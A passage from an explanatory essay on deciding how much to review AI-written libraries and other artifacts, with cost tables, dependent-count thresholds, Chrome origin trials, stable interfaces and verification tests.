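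A company that publishes widely used software could follow the rule exactly and still check too little, unless it counts its users' costs. Suppose the 200 dependents belong to other companies, which would have to pay for their own repairs. The library's owner would pay only the $2,000 for a replacement, so a 4-percentage-point reduction in risk would be worth $80 to the owner, who would skip the $800 review. The same reduction would be worth $4,080 to the owner and the other companies combined.

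### Finding out which work matters

To use the rule, a company has to predict how many dependents an artifact will have. This is easiest when the AI replaces something people already use, because the new version takes over the old one's dependents. Bun's developers knew before they started that their translation would have to work for many people. For new work, the prediction may be little better than a guess. Koçulu had little reason to expect that a few lines that pad text would disrupt installations around the world.

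If dependents are as unevenly spread as in the package registries, the average number per library won't help much in deciding what to review. Suppose AI writes 100 small libraries like the one for dates. One will gain 200 dependents and the other 99 will gain two each, but nobody knows which one will gain 200. The average is about four. With the costs above, a review is worthwhile only for a library that will have more than 36 dependents, so someone going by the average would review none of them and miss the one that needed it.

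The company could instead review each library when it reaches 20 dependents. If the review finds a fault, the recall costs $12,000, which is more than fixing the library before release but much less than $102,000.

| Policy for the 100 libraries | Cost of reviews | Expected recall cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review none | $0 | $19,950 | $19,950 |
| Review all before release | $80,000 | $3,990 | $83,990 |
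| Review at 20 dependents | $800 | $16,350 | $17,150 |

The saving over reviewing no libraries is a modest $2,800, but nobody has to predict which library will become important. The saving would be larger if the most popular library had 2,000 dependents instead of 200.

npm already uses a threshold of this kind to protect maintainers' accounts. GitHub's *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) announced that anyone maintaining a package with more than 500 dependents or a million weekly downloads had to use two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity when logging in. This makes it harder to steal the account but doesn't check the code. Low-use packages need some protection too, since attackers can start with those. After a self-copying worm spread through npm, GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and announced two-factor authentication for publishing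 packages, according to Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025).

A threshold works only if the company counts the right dependents. Only one package depended directly on Debian's *ncurses-bin*, so a threshold based on direct dependents would never have triggered a review. No count includes undeclared dependents. Developers might also copy a library to keep it below the threshold, which would make faults harder to trace. A quick, routine review would give them less reason to do this.

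### Limiting how far work spreads

Google limits the use of some new features in its Chrome browser so that websites don't come to depend on them too soon. According to a project description on Ecosyste.ms, earlier experimental features were too widely available, and their use "grew unchecked". Google now runs "origin trials", in which a website can register to use an experimental feature for a fixed period. Google Chrome's *Origin Trials Guide for Web Developers* explains that Chrome switches the feature off everywhere if it appears in more than 0.5% of all page loads. Google occasionally allows a higher limit when a test needs more users.

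Chromium's *Running an Origin Trial* also limits trials to about 24 weeks, and a feature's developers can get an extension only if they show substantial progress towards a proper release. A company could apply these rules to AI-written libraries or datasets, although the rules weren't written for AI-made features.

Such a limit would be expensive if it became permanent. Suppose the company capped the date library at 20 users, and the other 180 teams each spent $300 writing their own version, for a total of $54,000. A recall of the unreviewed library would then involve 180 fewer dependents at $500 each, but with a 5% chance of a recall, the cap would lower the expected cost by only $4,500. If each team's version also had a 5% chance of a serious fault, about nine would be faulty, and the company would have to find each one separately. So for useful work, a company should usually cap use only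 during a trial.

An expiry date can prompt people to recheck AI-written work, but it doesn't stop them from using the work after that date. A company might decide, for instance, that an AI-written market estimate is valid for six months unless somebody checks it again. Each renewal is a chance to ask who still uses the estimate and whether the original sources still support it. But people may renew it out of habit, and a manager who copied it into a budget last year may never see that it has expired.

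Deliberately interrupting a software service can reveal dependents that no record lists. Google's engineers have taken down Chubby, an internal service that other systems rely on, when it had been more reliable than promised. These outages exposed newly built systems that couldn't cope without it. A company could do the same with an AI-written service for a few minutes on a quiet day, as long as nobody's safety depends on it. An interruption reveals only the dependents that need the service at that moment, so it could miss a program that runs once a year to prepare the tax return.

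### Making replacement easier

A company can also accept that many things will depend on an artifact and try to make it cheaper to replace. The usual way is a stable interface, a small set of documented functions that dependents use without relying on the code behind them. If this reduced the cost of repairing each dependent of the date library from $500 to $200, the recall cost would fall from $102,000 to $42,000. At a 5% chance of recall, the interface would have an expected saving of $3,000, more than the AI saved by writing the library.

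Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, reaches a related conclusion about buying AI systems. In Tewari's model, a firm can deploy a system now, run a limited pilot or wait. The parameter *ρ* is the share of later AI progress that an early system can gain without new investment. If the best available technology improves from 100 to 150, a system with a *ρ* of 0.2 reaches 110, while one with a *ρ* of 0.8 reaches 140. Above a certain value of *ρ*, deploying immediately is better than piloting or waiting. When *ρ* is low, faster progress can make waiting sensible, because a firm that commits now would miss most of the improvement.

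Tewari works for a venture capital firm, and the paper contains no data on how real companies fared. It also models how firms take advantage of better AI, not how they remove faulty work. But the same design helps with both, because a firm that can easily swap AI models can also drop one it no longer trusts.

An interface can't protect dependents from every change, as Hyrum's law suggests. It also doesn't make it easier to check past work, such as dates that the old version wrote into contracts.

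Keeping a substitute ready can make replacement even faster. For the date library, this could be an older library that the company continues to maintain. A substitute that nobody runs may fail when the company needs it, as with the Debian packages whose declared alternatives turned out to be unusable. Sending a small share of everyday work through the substitute would show whether it still works and reveal differences between the two versions. But keeping a substitute ready takes money and staff. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes the same trade-off for reliable services, where a company pays for spare equipment and its engineers have less time to build what customers want.

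Tomašev and colleagues suggest naming a backup agent to take over if the first misses a deadline. This helps if an agent stops halfway, but it does little about a fault found a year later, because the backup doesn't replace work that is already finished. They also propose giving people some tasks that AI could do, so that people keep their skills. This may be more useful for recall, because someone would still know how to do the job after the company withdraws the AI's work.

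### Checking instead of banning

Forbidding AI to write anything that many other things will depend on would rule out some of the work that is easiest to check. The modern calendar repeats every 400 years, which is 146,097 days, so a test could compare the date library's weekday for each of those days with an independent source. A machine-checked proof may be possible for other properties that someone can state exactly. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of a late-found fault from 5% to 0.1% would reduce the expected recall cost from $5,100 to $102, even with 200 dependents.

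Other parts of the same library would need different checks. Governments change their time zones and the dates when clocks go forward, so a test written today may not cover next year's rules. The company would have to keep comparing the library with a list of the current rules.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a task until someone can check each part of the result. This works well if the parts are fairly independent, but checking them separately can miss faults in how they connect. For example, one part might write 4 March as 03/04 and another might read it as 3 April, although both pass their own tests. The combined result needs testing too, preferably by people or models that didn't write the parts.

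They also want some checks to be compulsory for certain kinds of work, such as financial transactions and health data, so that nobody can skip them to save time. A company could add any artifact above a certain reach to that list. It would then check a function more strictly once hundreds of programs used it, even if the function had seemed too trivial to need precautions when the AI wrote it.

The hardest decisions concern work that many things will depend on and that nobody can check well, such as defining an active customer. There is no correct definition to compare the AI's with, and its problems may become clear only when people dispute bonuses that depend on it. Under the rule, giving the task to a person helps only if that person is less likely to get it wrong. A better approach would be to have one department use the AI's definition for a few months and to keep it out of contracts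 during that time.
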